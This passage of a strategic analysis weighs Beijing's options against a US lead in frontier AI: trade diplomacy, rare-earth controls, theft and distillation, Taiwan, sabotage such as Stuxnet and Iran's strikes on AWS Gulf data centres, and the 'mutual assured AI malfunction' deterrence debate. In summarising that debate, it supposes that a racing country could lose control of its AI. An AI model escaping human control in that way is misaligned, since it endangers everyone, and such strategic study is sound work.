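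None of these agreements limits the American lead or mentions the Party's fear of subversion. Bessent said on the same occasion that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The new chip restrictions came three days before the presidents met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the improvement in relations.

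An attack on an American laboratory would probably end Beijing's diplomatic progress with Washington at once, and might delay the laboratory's work by a few months. The earlier meetings extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and created a framework for lower tariffs on $30 billion of trade, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

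### Minerals, theft and Taiwan

China can also put pressure on the United States without attacking anyone. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chip-making equipment and weapons. On 9 October 2025 it announced strict new export rules, under which officials would review case by case any sales for use in advanced chips or military AI. Three weeks later Xi and Trump agreed on a truce, under which China suspended the new rules for a year and Washington did the same with a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

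This is good evidence that Beijing can win some relief from American technology controls through economic pressure. But the relief was limited, because Washington tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026. Mineral controls could slow the construction of new American data centres and weapons, but they would not affect an AI model that already existed. Each time China uses mineral controls, other countries also have more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries.

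Theft is better suited to closing a technological lead. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method known as distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

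Governments have spied on one another for centuries, and have usually responded to catching spies with arrests, expulsions and sanctions. Espionage would also show Beijing some of what American laboratories keep private, and stolen weights would let China test its own networks against the most dangerous model. But Delaney points out that China might not be able to compete even with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them. American laboratories will also work harder to prevent further thefts the more successful a theft is.

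Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China could threaten that supply with military exercises or a partial blockade, and an invasion would probably stop it. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, so in the short run the leading laboratories could continue training and running their models, though the shortage would prevent them from expanding. Pressure on Taiwan would therefore reduce an AI lead only slowly, and would not stop a system that was only months away.

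A planner who feared military decline might still want to use force over Taiwan, for the same reasons China has used it near its borders before, even though defeat could end Party rule. A war with the United States over Taiwan would also make other attacks more likely. Delaney expects that strikes on AI infrastructure there would then seem less outlandish.

### Sabotage and the attacks in the Gulf

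Sabotage means secretly damaging a project, while a strike is an open military attack. The best-known sabotage of a technology programme is Stuxnet, malicious software that probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium before researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and experts have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. Iran replaced the machines without starting a war, and within a few years it was enriching more uranium than before.

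The Iranian case shows that sabotage can stay below the level of war but may not delay the target for long. China would face a harder task because the United States could retaliate far more strongly than Iran could, and because there would be several targets. If China delayed one of the three leading American AI companies by six months, the other two would still be ahead of China, and the victim could recover some of its losses by buying computing power from others.

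Data centres are now targets in war. In March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that they were still offline. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirmed on 15 September that it could not restart several of the sites.

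AWS divides each region into zones, separate groups of data centres, so that one accident does not stop the whole service. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that damage to several zones had in effect taken the Bahrain region offline. In the UAE, AWS could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another attack on Amazon's main hub in Bahrain in July, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

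The attacks show that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for half a year or more. They also show that such a loss may matter little to a large company. Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026 alone, and customers who kept copies elsewhere could move their work. A laboratory that kept copies of its weights and code in several places would lose computing power in such an attack but keep its knowledge.

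Iran is a poor guide to what China would do. Iran was already at war, so its strikes did not start one, and they hit ordinary cloud services in countries without nuclear weapons. China would be breaking a peace it profits from. Destroying an American data centre in the Gulf would be less dangerous than destroying one in Texas, but it would anger countries that sell China much of its oil, and the leading laboratories would still have most of their computers in the United States.

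### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks already restrains the race for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

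Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a race could end in two ways. A country that rushes might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. If it succeeds and keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would be fairly easy. Knowing this, no country should dare to seek a monopoly.

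They also explain why a country with nuclear weapons might still be afraid. A rival could gain "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue others without neutralizing their nuclear deterrent, for example by suddenly wrecking critical infrastructure. A Party security official would fear something similar from hacking. But the argument is about the survival of states, so it would also apply to a democratic China.

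Hendrycks and colleagues admit the arrangement would need care. They want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. They hope these steps will keep the threat of sabotage credible while making an actual attack less deadly.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised several objections in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

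| Objection | Reply | What it means for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many targets, and a country can disperse or protect them | Frontier AI needs huge concentrations of chips, and the threat only has to make racing a bad bet | China might delay a project, but would struggle to stop the whole American effort |
| No clear threshold separates acceptable progress from an intolerable threat | Vague limits can still deter, and the automation of AI research would be a warning sign | Leaders could wait too long or react to a false alarm |
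| Spies may misjudge how advanced a rival's project is | Large projects with many employees are hard to hide | Spies can report what a model does now, but not what its successor will do |

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about thresholds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a laboratory can automate its research a little more each month. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing" and notes that even automated research is a fuzzy line. He also gives the best reply, that an attacker can show where its limits are by starting with mild measures and increasing the pressure. But the victim has to understand the message, which it won't if it takes secret sabotage for an accident, and an attacker that explains what it did can no longer deny it.

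The reply about targets is stronger for now, because large data centres are visible and take years to replace. But better targeting cannot remove another difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that threatens to retaliate has to act only after an attack, while a government carrying out its threat under MAIM would have to attack first, in peacetime, on the basis of a forecast.

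Delaney restates the case as three claims and gives his own estimate of each:

1. China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying Delaney's estimates gives about 25% for the whole argument. The chance of a successful Chinese attack is higher, at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. That figure is not directly comparable with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that preventive war is unlikely, because Delaney counts cyberattacks as well as war and is considering a race in which superintelligence is possible.

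Delaney's estimates also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks successfully but the United States refuses to back down, a risk Beijing should heed. This figure excludes failed attacks. He offers all these estimates as personal judgements, so they are more useful for showing where the argument could fail than for predicting what will happen.

Delaney uses "disempowered" to mean that the Party has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. The Party's doctrine makes his first claim more plausible, since its leaders could expect to lose power even if China kept its army and its influence. The doctrine's effect on the second claim is less clear, because an attack could also cost them power. The doctrine might strengthen the third claim if Americans believed that a party fighting to survive would not back down. But China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed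 by little action, and Delaney thinks Washington might treat the next one as a bluff.

He also notes that China might agree to limit its own AI if the United States slowed down. Sabotage would look like an attempt to stop a dangerous race if China combined it with such an offer, but if China were still racing, it would look like an attempt to win and would make American retaliation more likely.

### Which choices suit a frightened Party

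If Beijing sees a foreign lead in AI as a threat to the regime, its better choices are mostly inside China. Officials who fear what Chinese citizens will learn from American AI can change what reaches them without America's permission. Destroying an American laboratory would still leave America as an example to those citizens.

Closure is much less useful if Beijing's fear is military. A general who expects American AI to locate China's missiles will want more missiles, better decoys and better Chinese AI. He would also have a stronger case for sabotage than a censor would, because delaying American AI might give China time to protect its forces. Ordinary military fear is therefore at least as strong a reason for the more violent choices as fear for the regime is.

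China's generals and censors both fear hacking, which gives Beijing its strongest motive for sabotage, especially if only one laboratory had the dangerous system and Chinese spies were sure of that. Even then, Beijing could instead disconnect its most sensitive networks, use its own models to search them for flaws, or try to steal the system. These measures might fail, but they would not give Washington a reason for war.

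A failed attack could bring about what the Party fears. American sanctions might cause mass unemployment in China, and American intelligence agencies might publish what they know about the wealth of Chinese leaders. Washington could also put the laboratories under military direction, protect them better and spend more on them. An American government that had never planned to overthrow the Party might decide that it had to do so to be safe.

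Japan's leaders made such a mistake in 1941. An American oil embargo was weakening their country every month, so they attacked Pearl Harbor while they still had a chance. The attack sank or damaged much of the American battle fleet, but the United States rebuilt its navy and demanded unconditional surrender. By the end of 1948, the victors had dissolved Japan's armed forces and hanged Tojo Hideki, the prime minister who had led it into the war.

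Domestic politics make secret sabotage an especially poor option for China's leaders. They cannot claim credit for a success without admitting to an attack, and if the sabotage fails in public, everyone will know who ordered it. That would give Xi's colleagues reason to blame him, and him reason to suspect them, when the Party most needed to be united.
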